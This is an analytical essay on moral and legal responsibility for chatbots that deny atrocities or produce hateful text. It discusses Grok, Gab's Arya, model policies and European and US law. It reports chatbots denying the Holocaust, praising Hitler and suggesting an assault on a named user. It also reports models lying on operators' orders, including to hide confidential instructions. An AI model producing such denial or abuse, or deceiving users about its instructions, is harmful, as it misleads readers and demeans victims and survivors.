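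The encyclopedia describes an Italian case about a platform's responsibility. Four students uploaded a video to YouTube in which they assaulted a disabled person, and Google took it down two months later, when the police asked. A judge convicted three Google executives of breaching data protection law, but an appeal court acquitted them in 2012. Critics of the conviction argued that a platform cannot approve every upload and that punishing it would encourage censorship. Others thought it immoral for Google to profit from the service and take no responsibility for the damage.

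The critics are right about the first hours of a post, when the platform cannot know about it. Once somebody credibly reports the reply about Babyn Yar, the platform knows, and leaving it up is a choice. The platform is more involved when it recommends the reply than when it only hosts it, because it designed its software to promote whatever draws a reaction, and shocking falsehoods often do.

### Changing the facts

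When a user asks a chatbot for insults about Jews and gets them, despite an unobjectionable system prompt from the operator, the user intended the abuse and helped cause it. The user's request excuses the developer only in some circumstances.

OpenAI (2025) gives two examples in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document on how it wants its models to behave. The model agrees when a short, balding professor asks for jokes at his own expense, but declines when someone who taunts a schoolmate for being gay asks for new ideas. Users can consent to abuse only on their own behalf. The excuse that a user requested the output is therefore strongest in a private conversation where the output concerns only that user, and weak when a chatbot posts in public about other people.

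Responsibility also depends on how much effort the user needed to get the output. If a user spends hours on technical tricks to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, much of the blame shifts to that user. But when a plain request is enough, as it was for Grok in March 2026, the developer cannot present itself as the victim of an attack. Nor can it do so in the Babyn Yar case, because the student did not ask for a denial.

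**An employee changes the prompt alone.** Suppose an engineer adds the Babyn Yar instruction without permission. The engineer is fully responsible, and the company did not want the result. But the company decided who could edit the prompt, whether a second person had to approve an edit, and how closely anyone watched the output. If it had good controls and corrected the problem quickly, blaming a rogue employee is a decent excuse the first time. The excuse is much weaker the second time, and xAI gave this kind of explanation twice in three months.

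The company should also be able to support its excuse with the record of edits, which only it holds, because outsiders can't check a story about an unnamed person. Even a good excuse only reduces blame. The operator still owes a correction to the people who read the chatbot's denial, just as an editor would publish one if a printer slipped a lie into the newspaper.

If the model maker's terms ban atrocity denial, an operator who deliberately builds a chatbot to deny atrocities has broken an agreement as well as deceived people. The ban shows that the maker did not want this use, and it warns operators who might have been careless. How much further it reduces the maker's responsibility depends on enforcement. A maker that runs the model on its own servers, gets a credible complaint and keeps selling the operator access has accepted the use despite the ban.

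### The responsibility gap

A third common excuse is that nobody can predict what a language model will write. Matthias develops this idea as a philosophical problem. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from the terrain it crosses and then drives into a hole. Its operator gave no such command, and the programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle acted on information it gathered after leaving Earth. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over such machines to be fairly held responsible for what they do, and he calls this the responsibility gap. He thinks that giving up the machines is unrealistic and that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close the gap.

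His argument applies only to a machine that does something nobody told it to do. Unpredictability would excuse an operator only if the chatbot did something other than what the operator asked for, so it does not excuse an operator who wrote down the result it wanted and got it. Tay was close to the lift example because it learned from its users, which most current chatbots do not do.

A written instruction closes the responsibility gap only for the results it describes. When Grok cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll in May 2025, the most likely cause was an instruction about South Africa, and its author may well not have expected that effect. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model hateful, probably did create a responsibility gap, but only until researchers published the finding. The encyclopedia gives an older example of a programmer whose experimental computer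 worm copied itself across the internet much faster than he had expected. People could argue then about whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept the same surprise as an excuse today.

Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but for chatbots it is close to the main one, because whoever releases an unpredictable program to the public has full control over the decision to release it. Miller and colleagues raised this objection to Microsoft's release of Tay.

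The word "unpredictable" also tends to describe single answers, while a developer can estimate the total:

expected hateful replies = number of replies × rate

A chatbot that sends five million replies a week, and writes something hateful in one of every 100,000, will produce about 50 hateful replies a week. The operator cannot predict which replies will be hateful, but it can measure the rate before release and decide whether 50 a week is acceptable.

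### Many hands

It is also hard to identify who is responsible for a decision when many people contribute to it. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. In the 1990s Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to software.

The encyclopedia's classic case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes of the overdoses included software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame a single person, because each failure might have been harmless without the others.

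In the Babyn Yar denial, the operator's instruction is wrong before anyone else acts. Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 is more like the Therac-25 case, because different people may have written the old instructions, kept them in the code, switched them back on and missed the result in testing. Publishing the system prompt does not show who did each of these things.

Thompson's solution to the problem of many hands was to hold each official responsible for what he or she contributed, unless ignorance or compulsion excused it. He rejected the view that only the person at the top is responsible for a decision, and the view that everyone involved is equally responsible. For a chatbot company, this makes the problem mostly one of evidence, which a dated record of who wrote and approved each instruction would largely solve. A company that keeps no such record has helped create the confusion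 over who was responsible and should not benefit from it. People demeaned by the output can reasonably hold the company as a whole accountable without waiting for it to work out which employee was at fault.

### The case for partisan and offensive chatbots

There is a serious argument for letting operators give their chatbots strong opinions. Hundreds of millions of people talk to models from a handful of companies. If those companies all train their models towards the same cautious, centrist views, they could narrow public debate more than any newspaper owner has. Openly conservative, socialist or religious chatbots would divide that influence among more viewpoints, as a partisan press does. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a related reason for developers to show restraint, which is that a company that trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society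 would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

This argument works for values and emphasis but, like Torba's defence of Gab, does not cover atrocity denial. Drawing the line there is difficult because somebody has to decide which facts are settled. The Chinese Communist Party condemns accounts of the past that it dislikes as "historical nihilism", and its censors would welcome a general rule that chatbots must not contradict established history. Any such rule should rest on evidence that independent historians can examine, not on a government's ruling, and should cover only events that no serious historian disputes. For example, a chatbot may give a range for the number of people Chinese troops killed in Beijing in June 1989, because the number is uncertain, but it must not deny or cast doubt on the fact that they killed people.

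Some legitimate work also needs hateful text. A teacher may want to show a class what Nazi propaganda looked like, and a moderation team needs examples to train its filters. OpenAI's 2025 rules allow some of this. If a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and for an explanation of the harm, the model may quote a line if it labels the source and criticises it. Quoting the line without criticism breaks the rules. The model may also translate or classify hateful text that users supply, because they already have it. It may invent government statistics for satire, because a person who asks for them does not expect the truth.

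Historical role-play is harder to get right. Digital Hate Review describes an app, Historical Figures, whose simulated Nazi officials expressed remorse and claimed that they had tried to prevent the Holocaust. The officials who organised the genocide did neither, and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, defended the extermination of the Jews in a speech to his senior officers in October 1943. A simulation that reproduced Himmler's views would be hateful but could teach something if historians' commentary appeared beside it. The remorseful version is more pleasant to read but misrepresents who was responsible.

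### Whether disclosure is enough

An operator should generally be free to give its chatbot any opinions it likes, provided it is open about them. A reader who learns that a chatbot argues for one party can discount what it writes or go elsewhere, although the experiments on slanted chatbots suggest that people discount less than they should. OpenAI does not require operators to disclose such opinions. In one of its examples, an operator tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model answers a user's question as if the view were its own. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

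Disclosure helps much less when a chatbot makes a false claim of fact. A notice that a chatbot is "right-wing" or "uncensored" doesn't tell the student that German units shot 33,771 people at Babyn Yar. To correct the deception, the operator would have to announce that its chatbot makes false statements about this massacre, and few operators who want people to believe the statements will do that. Even with a frank notice, the statements would still insult survivors. On a social network, people may also see the reply without the notice, particularly in a screenshot.

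A label works for fiction because it changes how readers interpret a sentence. Nobody takes a character's lies in a play for the author's account of history. The useful test is whether a reader who has seen the disclosure would still take the answer as a claim about what happened. Readers usually would not take satire that way, but they would still take a general assistant's answer to a history question as such a claim.

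Even a convincing label may leave other problems. In *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025) consider AI recreations of Holocaust survivors, which museums might use to let visitors question people who have died. They apply a test by the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm that has five conditions, only one of which is transparency. The person must also have consented, the recreation must have some positive value, its makers must reduce the risks, and the setting must not be one that calls for a real human being. Existing projects mostly play back answers that survivors recorded. A generative version could attribute invented words to a survivor, and visitors could not identify those words from a sign at the museum door.

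### What model makers allow operators to do

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, operators (which OpenAI calls "developers") direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work subject to both. The blogger Mowshowitz compared the new edition with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged".

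Under that order of authority, some rules bind everyone and others are defaults that an operator can switch off. The October 2025 edition sorts the rules that bear on denial like this:

| Rule for the model | Can an operator override it? |
|---|---|
| Do not produce hateful content about protected groups | No |
| Do not praise or aid violent extremist agendas | No |
| Take an objective point of view | Yes |
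| Do not lie | Yes, with an explicit instruction |
| Treat no topic as off limits | Yes, even by implication |

OpenAI's rule on hateful content covers slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises people because of traits such as race or religion. Holocaust denial falls under this rule because it accuses Jews of inventing the murder of their own families, though the model has to infer this. Denial of the 1989 killings in Beijing fits less well, because the soldiers did not choose their victims by race or religion. An operator's instruction to deny those killings would mainly conflict with the rules on objectivity and lying, both of which the operator can override. OpenAI gives an evasive answer about Tiananmen as an example of a violation, but the rule it violates is the easiest to override.

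OpenAI partly addresses this. Its red line on manipulation at scale might cover a propaganda campaign. It also warns operators that using a model to mislead people may break its separate usage policies and lead to the loss of their accounts. That protection works only if OpenAI notices the misuse, whereas a refusal stops the lie before anyone reads it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the company meant an earlier edition to list every reason for refusing a request, so an omission from the list was significant.

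OpenAI also relies on the market to restrain operators, reasoning that those who restrict their users too much will lose them. That may work against an annoying customer-service bot, but not against an operator whose customers want denial, and the people such a chatbot demeans are not its customers.

The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 does not include hateful content among its few absolute prohibitions, so much depends on the model's judgment of harm. It does make honesty close to absolute. Operators may give Claude a persona, restrict its subjects or have it argue one side, but they may not turn it against users, and Claude should not sincerely assert something it believes to be false. As written, this covers denial of the Beijing killings as well as the Holocaust. Anthropic's usage policy separately bans hateful content and conspiracy stories that target particular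 groups. xAI's acceptable use policy, as it stood in January 2025, relied more on general duties to obey the law and avoid harming people, so operators had to work out how those duties applied to subjects like Holocaust denial.

Published rules do not guarantee how a model behaves. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Standard GPT-4o nearly always promoted the conspiracy theories that Costello and colleagues assigned to it. Claude Mythos 5.1 will state some falsehoods on an operator's orders, which is hard to reconcile with a near-absolute rule on honesty.

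### Which instructions a model should refuse

The arguments so far support a fairly short list. A model should refuse an operator's instruction to do any of the following:

- tell people who ask a sincere question that a documented atrocity did not happen, or that its victims invented it
- demean people for their religion, ethnicity or a similar trait, outside clearly framed quotation or fiction
- deny, when a user sincerely asks, that it has instructions on the subject

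A chatbot should accept instructions to argue for a party, to play a character in a labelled drama, or to avoid a subject. A bank, for example, may reasonably not want its assistant to discuss Tiananmen. The assistant can then say that it cannot help with that question, which lets the user look elsewhere, but it should not say that nothing happened.

The third item goes further than OpenAI's 2025 rules. The rules let operators keep their instructions confidential, which is sensible for trade secrets, and the model normally declines to discuss them. But if an operator explicitly marks an instruction as confidential, OpenAI allows the model to lie as a last resort to protect it. An operator could use this to hide a slant from a user who suspects one. A model can keep the wording of a prompt private without denying that the prompt exists.

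A model usually cannot check who the operator is, so a denialist could claim to run a museum. The best protection is to include the context in the answer. If the chatbot introduces a denialist claim as propaganda and sets the evidence beside it, a museum has most of what it needs and an impostor gains very little. This will spoil some good work, such as a play in which a denier speaks uninterrupted. That loss seems acceptable because a playwright can get the text in other ways and the framing need only appear once.

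### When the weights are public

All this assumes that the model maker still has some control over the model. When the weights are open, the maker sets its rules through a licence, and licences differ considerably.

| Licence | Example | Limit that bears on denial |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek R1 | None |
| Apache 2.0 | xAI's Grok-1 | None |
| Llama community licence | Meta's Llama models | Bans harassment and the deliberate promotion of disinformation |
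| Responsible AI licence (RAIL) | BLOOM, a 2022 model by an international group of researchers | Bans spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others |

The RAIL licence comes closest to describing atrocity denial, and anyone who passes the model on must also pass on the restriction. But a denier could argue from the phrase about harming others that the restriction doesn't apply to them, since many deniers present themselves as seekers of truth.

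Enforcement is a bigger problem than wording. A company that sells access through its own servers can examine the traffic, subject to its privacy promises, and close an account within minutes, but it can't see how others use a model on their own servers once it has published the weights. Meta can end an operator's licence and demand that it delete the model, but Meta first has to find out which model the operator is running, which Gab has never disclosed. Then it has to go to court, perhaps in another country, while the chatbot stays online. If the operator is anonymous, Meta's demand may never reach it.

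Refusal training is the only restriction that stays with a model's weights when they are copied. Operators can remove it by fine-tuning, but that would take more work and money for an operator like Gab, which seems to have relied mainly on written instructions.

Other companies keep some control after the model maker has lost it. A site that hosts models can withdraw one, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan. A cloud provider can stop renting computers to an operator, and a social network can suspend a chatbot's account, which in the Babyn Yar case would have been more effective than any licence. The model maker can still warn people about what it has learned and train the next version better. Because it cannot recall the weights once they are published, it should test beforehand how readily the model will deny a massacre.

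## When European law holds a developer liable

Publicly denying the Holocaust is a crime in France, Germany and many other European countries, even if a model's licence or an operator's terms of use allow it. Legislators wrote these laws with human speakers in mind. A criminal investigation in Paris may show whether the laws also apply to the companies and executives behind a chatbot.

### What the offence requires

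The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) sets a minimum standard for national laws. Prosecutors apply the national laws that implement it, which differ considerably between countries.

| Law | What a person must do in public | State of mind | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU minimum | Condone, deny or grossly trivialise an atrocity against an ethnic, religious or similar group, in a way likely to incite violence or hatred | Intent | At least 1 to 3 years |
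| France, Nazi crimes | Contest that they happened | Bad faith | 1 year |
| France, other atrocities | Deny, or outrageously minimise or trivialise, a crime for which a court has convicted someone | Intent | 1 year |
| Germany, Nazi genocide | Approve of, deny or downplay it, in a way capable of disturbing the public peace | Intent | 5 years |
| Germany, other atrocities | Approve of, deny or grossly trivialise one, in a way likely to incite hatred or violence and disturb the peace | Intent | 3 years |

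France banned Holocaust denial in 1990 by adding an article to its press law of 1881. The maximum fine is €45,000. According to a January 2026 report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the courts interpret the law's word "contest" broadly, to include insinuation, disguised denial and expressions of doubt. Disputing the number of victims at one particular camp is not an offence in itself, but grossly understating it in bad faith is.

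The courts also convicted Jean-Marie Le Pen, founder of the far-right National Front, for calling the gas chambers a "detail" of the history of the war. Another defendant had written on a social network that the Vel d'Hiv round-up was a minor episode. In July 1942, French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris, and the Germans murdered most of them at Auschwitz. The defendant argued that the law did not apply because French police had carried out the arrests. The Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, ruled that the law applied if convicted Nazis or members of a criminal Nazi organisation had decided on or organised the crime.

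By this standard, Grok's November 2025 post about the gas chambers is plain denial. Its May 2025 reply, which gave the figure of six million and then cast doubt on it, might also qualify, because a doubtful tone is no defence. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-83.959* (2023) also requires trial courts to determine what the disputed words mean, using evidence from outside the text if the parties raise it and it is needed. For a chatbot, that evidence could include the thread it was replying to. A lawyer might also try to introduce the system prompt, although it helps explain why the chatbot produced the words more than what they mean.

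The statement must also be public. A reply on X is clearly public, but a conversation in a chat window is harder to classify. The Cour de cassation held in 2012 that cameras do not by themselves make spoken words public, since the speaker must have wanted the public to hear them. Gab offered its Hitler character to anyone who opened the site, but each user saw only their own conversation. A French court could treat that as one publication to everybody or as thousands of private exchanges.

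The Assemblée nationale report quotes the law professor Evan Raschel, who finds the courts "very undemanding" about intent. Defendants need only know that they are publishing a denialist statement, even if they did not want to stir up racism. This is easy to prove against people who type their own posts. But xAI's staff may not have read Grok's reply before it appeared, and carelessness, though enough for moral blame, is not enough for this crime. Gab's staff are at greater legal risk because they wrote down the belief the chatbot was to express.

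### Which atrocities the law protects

Since 2017, France has also punished denial of other genocides, crimes against humanity and war crimes, but only if a French or international court has convicted someone of them. Parliament had passed a version without that condition, but the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws, struck it out because people could not have been sure what they were allowed to say about events that historians might still be debating.

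This condition excludes the Chinese cases, because no French or international court has convicted anyone for the killings in Beijing in June 1989 or for the mass detentions in Xinjiang. A chatbot that denies them therefore does not expose anyone to prosecution in France. German law has no such condition, so denying the persecution of the Uyghurs could be an offence there if a court found that the persecution was a crime against humanity and that the denial was likely to incite hatred. Denial of the Beijing killings fits the German offence less well, as it does OpenAI's rule on hateful content.

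The Conseil constitutionnel ruled in 2016 that the French ban on Holocaust denial neither targets nor prevents historical debate, though opponents had warned in 1990 that it would create an official version of the truth. Raschel observes that the defendants are mostly cranks on the internet, not researchers. The European Court of Human Rights has also accepted the ban. In 2003 it refused to protect Roger Garaudy, who had written a book denying the Holocaust, and described such denial as one of the most acute forms of racial defamation of Jews.

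In 2015, however, the human rights court ruled against Switzerland for convicting a Turkish politician who had called the Armenian genocide an "international lie". From 1915, the Ottoman authorities deported and killed Armenians in huge numbers. The court did not dispute that people had suffered, but it distinguished the case from Holocaust denial, which it presumes to incite hatred because of its history and context. A government that wanted to punish developers whose chatbots deny other atrocities would have to take this ruling into account.

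In January 2026, the Assemblée's law committee approved a clause that would write the French courts' broad reading of denial into the statute. A 2026 bill in the Sénat, the upper house, has a similar aim.

### Germany's public-peace test

Section 130 of the German criminal code punishes anyone who denies the Nazi genocide publicly or in a meeting "in a manner capable of disturbing the public peace" (translation from the UNODC legislation database). The denial does not have to cause a disturbance. A post with a million views would meet this test more easily than a chatbot answer that only one user read.

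German free-speech law distinguishes between facts and opinions. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, a journal for Jewish lawyers, false factual claims in conspiracy theories have no constitutional protection, but statements that mix fact and opinion are protected in cases of doubt. A chatbot's claim that nobody died in gas chambers is a false claim of fact with no opinion mixed in. Hateful insults may fall under another part of section 130, which covers incitement to hatred. That part originally mentioned only sections of the population. BUG's *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code* describes how Germany had to extend it to attacks on individual members of a group, as the EU decision requires. The change matters for posts that target one person, such as Grok's remark about a woman's Jewish surname.

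Jurisdiction is a practical obstacle. The EU decision requires each country to establish jurisdiction over online offences when the offender acts on its territory or the material is on a server there. An engineer in California who edits a system prompt on an American server may meet neither condition. The *German Criminal Code* covers some hateful content spread to Germany from abroad, but only if the offender is German or has their livelihood in Germany. Countries may go further than the EU minimum, and the Paris prosecutors evidently believe that French law covers a French-language post read in France.

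### A press law written for people

French law has a fixed order for deciding whom to prosecute over a published statement. For print, the publisher comes first, then the author, then the printer, and finally the people who sold or distributed it. If the publisher is on trial, the author becomes an accomplice. The documents behind the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2011-164 QPC* (2011) set out the order for online services:

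1. the publication director, if the message was fixed before the public received it
2. otherwise, the author
3. failing the author, the producer, meaning the person who set up the service

Every online service must have a publication director. If a company runs the service, the director is its legal representative, someone at the top of the company. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this arrangement in a 2004 case about Radio France because it penalises directors who neglected to check a statement when they had the chance.

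Grok's reply on X presumably exists as a complete text for an instant before the public can see it, so it is arguably fixed in advance. Nobody reads it in that instant, but software could check it, and xAI announced such checks in July 2025. The rule fits this case reasonably well if its purpose is to punish a failure to use available controls. In a private chat, the text often appears word by word as the model produces it, so there is no finished message to check.

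It is harder to identify someone for the second place in the order because no person composed the sentence. The user only asked a question, and the engineer who wrote the system prompt may never have mentioned Auschwitz. Gab is an easier case, since whoever wrote its instruction on the Holocaust supplied the substance of the denial. The criminal code also treats anyone who gives instructions for an offence as an accomplice, but complicity requires a principal offence, and a program cannot commit one.

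That leaves the producer, which seems the closest match for a chatbot's operator. In 2010, the Cour de cassation held that the president of a residents' association, who had set up a website for exchanging views on chosen subjects, could face prosecution as its producer over a visitor's message, even if he had not been monitoring the site. The Conseil constitutionnel softened this in 2011, ruling that a forum's creator is not criminally liable merely because of a user's message if he did not know its content before it went online.

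xAI could ask for the same protection, since it did not know what Grok would write. The weakness in this argument is that the rule protects people who give space to others. Grok is xAI's own product, and xAI decided to let it post without review. No settled French case law on chatbots is available to resolve the point.

Companies have a further defence because French law exempts them from criminal liability for offences that fall under this order. A prosecutor would normally have to pursue an individual director, author or producer instead. The EU decision requires countries to hold companies liable when a senior person commits denial for the company's benefit, or when that person's poor supervision lets a subordinate do so, and it lists winding up the company as a possible penalty. But it lets countries keep special rules on liability for the press and other media. To convict xAI itself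 of denial, prosecutors would probably have to persuade the court that a chatbot's output is not a press matter for this purpose.

### The Paris investigation

A Paris investigation into X's algorithms expanded in November 2025 to include Grok's post about the gas chambers. Two French campaign groups, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and SOS Racisme, filed complaints about the post, and three government ministers also reported it.

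French police and Europol, the EU's police agency, searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). By then the investigation also covered sexualised images of women and children that Grok had made. X called the allegations baseless. Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, for questioning on 20 April, but Musk did not appear.

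The prosecutors opened a judicial investigation on 6 May, which put investigating judges in charge of the case, and announced it the next day. The prosecutors' statement (Parquet de Paris, 2026) lists nine suspected offences. One is denial of a crime against humanity, facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok ("Contestation de crime contre l'humanité, facilitée par l'intelligence artificielle Grok"). The other eight concern matters including sexual images of children, deepfakes, personal data and interference with a data-processing system.

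The prosecutors do not say who made the Holocaust denial. They explicitly allege complicity over the images of children, but for the Holocaust post they name the offence itself and describe Grok as having facilitated it. This treats the program as a means of committing the offence, not as the offender. The offender could be the user who prompted the reply, or somebody at xAI if releasing Grok amounts to publishing what it writes.

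The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and xAI under formal investigation. Under French law, a judge can do this only if there is serious or consistent evidence that the person may have taken part in an offence. A formal investigation can lead to a trial but is not a finding of guilt. If Musk did not appear, the judges could issue a warrant that has the same effect.

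The statement does not specify which of the nine offences apply to which of the five parties. Yaccarino left X in July 2025, four months before the post about the gas chambers, so the request against her probably rests on other parts of the case. The three companies could be listed for offences outside press law.

The defence has so far been mostly political. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that Musk rejected the first accusations in July 2025 and called the investigation "politically motivated". That was before Grok's post, so his remark does not answer the charge of denial. X's lawyer, Kami Haeri, did not immediately comment on the announcement in May. The prosecutors wrote that the case began with reports to the justice system and that they want platforms to comply with the law that applies in France.

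In August 2026, several outlets reported that French magistrates were considering treating X as a co-author of its users' offences instead of as a host. *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) describes the reports as unconfirmed and notes that the change could in theory lead to heavier penalties or even a block on X in France. It would matter most for posts by ordinary users. Prosecutors have a simpler argument about Grok's posts, because the group that owns X also makes Grok.

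Later that month, Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reported that in a book due out on 2 September, Johanna Brousse, the prosecutor who heads the Paris cybercrime section, calls for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. Her office had already requested this in May, so the book adds no new legal step. Musk can cite it when he calls the case political, but the decision belongs to the judges, who do not appear to have announced one since.

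### When a civil court treats the text as the company's own

Civil courts can act without finding anyone guilty of a crime. In September 2025, the Hamburg regional court ordered xAI to stop spreading a false statement about Campact, a German campaign group. Grok had posted on X that taxpayers' money funded Campact, which relies on donations. The court treated the statement as xAI's own because it appeared on the account that xAI runs for Grok. xAI risks a fine of up to €250,000 if it breaks the order.

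The court's approach considerably helps the claimant. Campact had to show that the statement was false, that it harmed Campact and that it came from xAI's account. It did not have to find the line of the system prompt that had caused the error or prove that anybody at xAI wanted it. The court looked at who had presented the statement to the public, which outsiders can establish from the post itself.

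A Munich court took a similar approach in 2026 when it treated AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, as Google's own statements. Search engines have usually had more protection than newspapers because they link to pages that other people wrote. But an AI summary contains new sentences, and it can combine two accurate pages into a false claim that appears on neither. The website owners then have nothing to correct, so it is hard to see who would be responsible for the claim if Google were not.

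Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a simpler case in 2013, after Google's search box suggested the words "fraud" and "Scientology" alongside a businessman's name. It held that the suggestions were Google's own content, but that Google was liable only if it failed to act reasonably, normally after someone had complained. A court can therefore treat text as a company's own without holding the company liable as soon as the text appears.

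The new rulings have limits. The Hamburg order was an interim measure, which a court grants quickly and on limited evidence. Both cases are civil, so they do not establish the intent a criminal court needs to convict someone of denial. They also concern false claims that harm a particular claimant. Most hateful output attacks a whole group instead, and a member of a large group usually cannot sue over it.

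Holocaust denial is an exception in Germany. In 1979, the Federal Court of Justice ruled for a man whose Jewish grandfather was murdered at Auschwitz, in a case against a neighbour who had displayed posters calling the murder of six million Jews a swindle. The murders are a documented fact, and the court held that denying them attacks the personal dignity of Jews living today. If a court combined that ruling with the Hamburg one, a survivor could seek an order requiring a chatbot's operator to stop repeating the denial. The claim would not depend on whether the operator intended the output, so it is more promising than prosecution for someone who mainly wants the post removed.

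### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates how online services deal with illegal content. Other EU and national laws determine what content is illegal; the Act itself does not define hate speech or ban denial. A platform that stores users' posts is liable for an illegal post only if it knows the post is illegal and fails to act quickly.

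Under the Act, that protection covers information from users, except when a user acts under the platform's authority or control. X and Grok belong to the same group, so X's case looks weak if it argues that Grok's account is a user like any other. Gab is independent of X, so X can claim the protection for replies from Gab AI's account until someone reports them.

Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risk that their service spreads illegal content or harms fundamental rights, including before they add a feature that could seriously affect those risks, and then take reasonable steps to reduce it. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. These rules suit chatbots better than criminal law does, because the European Commission can examine whether X tested Grok properly without proving that anyone wanted a particular post. The rules don't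 cover a small operator's own website, even if the operator instructed its chatbot to deny the Holocaust.

In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features on X before releasing them in the EU. Sexualised images prompted the case, but the same duty applies to hateful text. A month earlier, the Commission had fined X €120 million under the Act for problems unrelated to Grok's outputs: misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers.

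### The AI Act

The AI Act has no general ban on hateful or denialist text. It prohibits manipulative techniques only when they distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and a false account of history will rarely meet that test. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The EU's voluntary code for these companies singles out four of these risks, including harmful manipulation but not hate speech. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety.

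These duties mostly don't cover the kind of cheap changes that turned other companies' models hateful. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model generally takes on a model maker's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning that costs a few hundred dollars uses far less than that, and writing a system prompt involves no training.

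Under a smaller rule, in force since August 2026, chatbots in the EU must make clear to people that they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. In 2024, Gab instructed Arya not to do this. If Gab still used that instruction for people in the EU, it could be breaking the rule by hiding that Arya is a machine. Arya's Holocaust denial would not be part of the breach.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

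Britain has no offence of Holocaust denial, so prosecutors have to show that the words break another law, for example by stirring up racial hatred or by being grossly offensive in an online message. The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms and search services to assess the risk of illegal content and to remove such content when they learn of it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

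The Act does not clearly cover a platform's own chatbot, because its main duties concern content from users, and it counts a bot as a user only if the platform does not control the bot. Gab AI's account on X meets that condition but Grok's may not, so X could have clearer duties over another company's chatbot than over its own. When a user shares Grok's output, the post becomes the user's content and the duties apply. In February 2026, the British government announced that it would extend the rules on illegal content to all chatbots. Those rules still might not cover posts like Grok's abuse about Hillsborough, because a post can be cruel and false without being illegal.

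### Compensation for a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, and a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove a defect, the court may presume one if it is at least likely. These rules would help claimants because the developer holds most of the evidence.

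But the directive covers only death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health. The directive does not cover insult, damage to reputation or false beliefs about history. A survivor who became clinically ill after reading a chatbot's denial could try to claim, but would have to show that the output caused the illness, which is difficult when the person has met the same lie many times before.

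It is also unclear whether false text can make software defective. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The writer had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's introduction likewise states that information is not a product. A developer would rely on this case, while a claimant would reply that a chatbot is made to produce text and a newspaper only carries text that somebody else wrote.

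## When United States law holds a developer liable

Gab's Holocaust denial, which could be a crime in France or Germany, is lawful in the United States. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and the Supreme Court has never recognised an exception for hate speech. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Court struck down a ban on disparaging trademarks, and all eight justices who took part agreed that the government may not suppress an idea because people find it offensive. Falsehood alone does not remove protection either. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against lying about military honours. A law against Holocaust denial would very probably fail too, since it would punish an opinion about history without requiring proof that the denial had injured a specific person.

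### What American law does punish

Some hateful output can still break the law:

- incitement, where the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed (*Brandenburg v. Ohio*, 1969)
- true threats, where the speaker at least consciously disregards a substantial risk that others will take the words as a threat of violence (*Counterman v. Colorado*, 2023)
- defamation, a false factual claim that damages the reputation of an identifiable person
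- discrimination, such as refusing someone a job or a home because of race or religion

Grok's posts of July 2025 come closer to these exceptions than anything in Gab's instructions, because some of them suggested how to break into a real, named X user's house and assault him. But incitement and threats both require a state of mind, which a program doesn't have. A prosecutor would have to prove that the user who asked for the suggestions, or someone at xAI, had it. xAI's loosely worded instructions to Grok that month are weak evidence that anyone at the company wanted a break-in.

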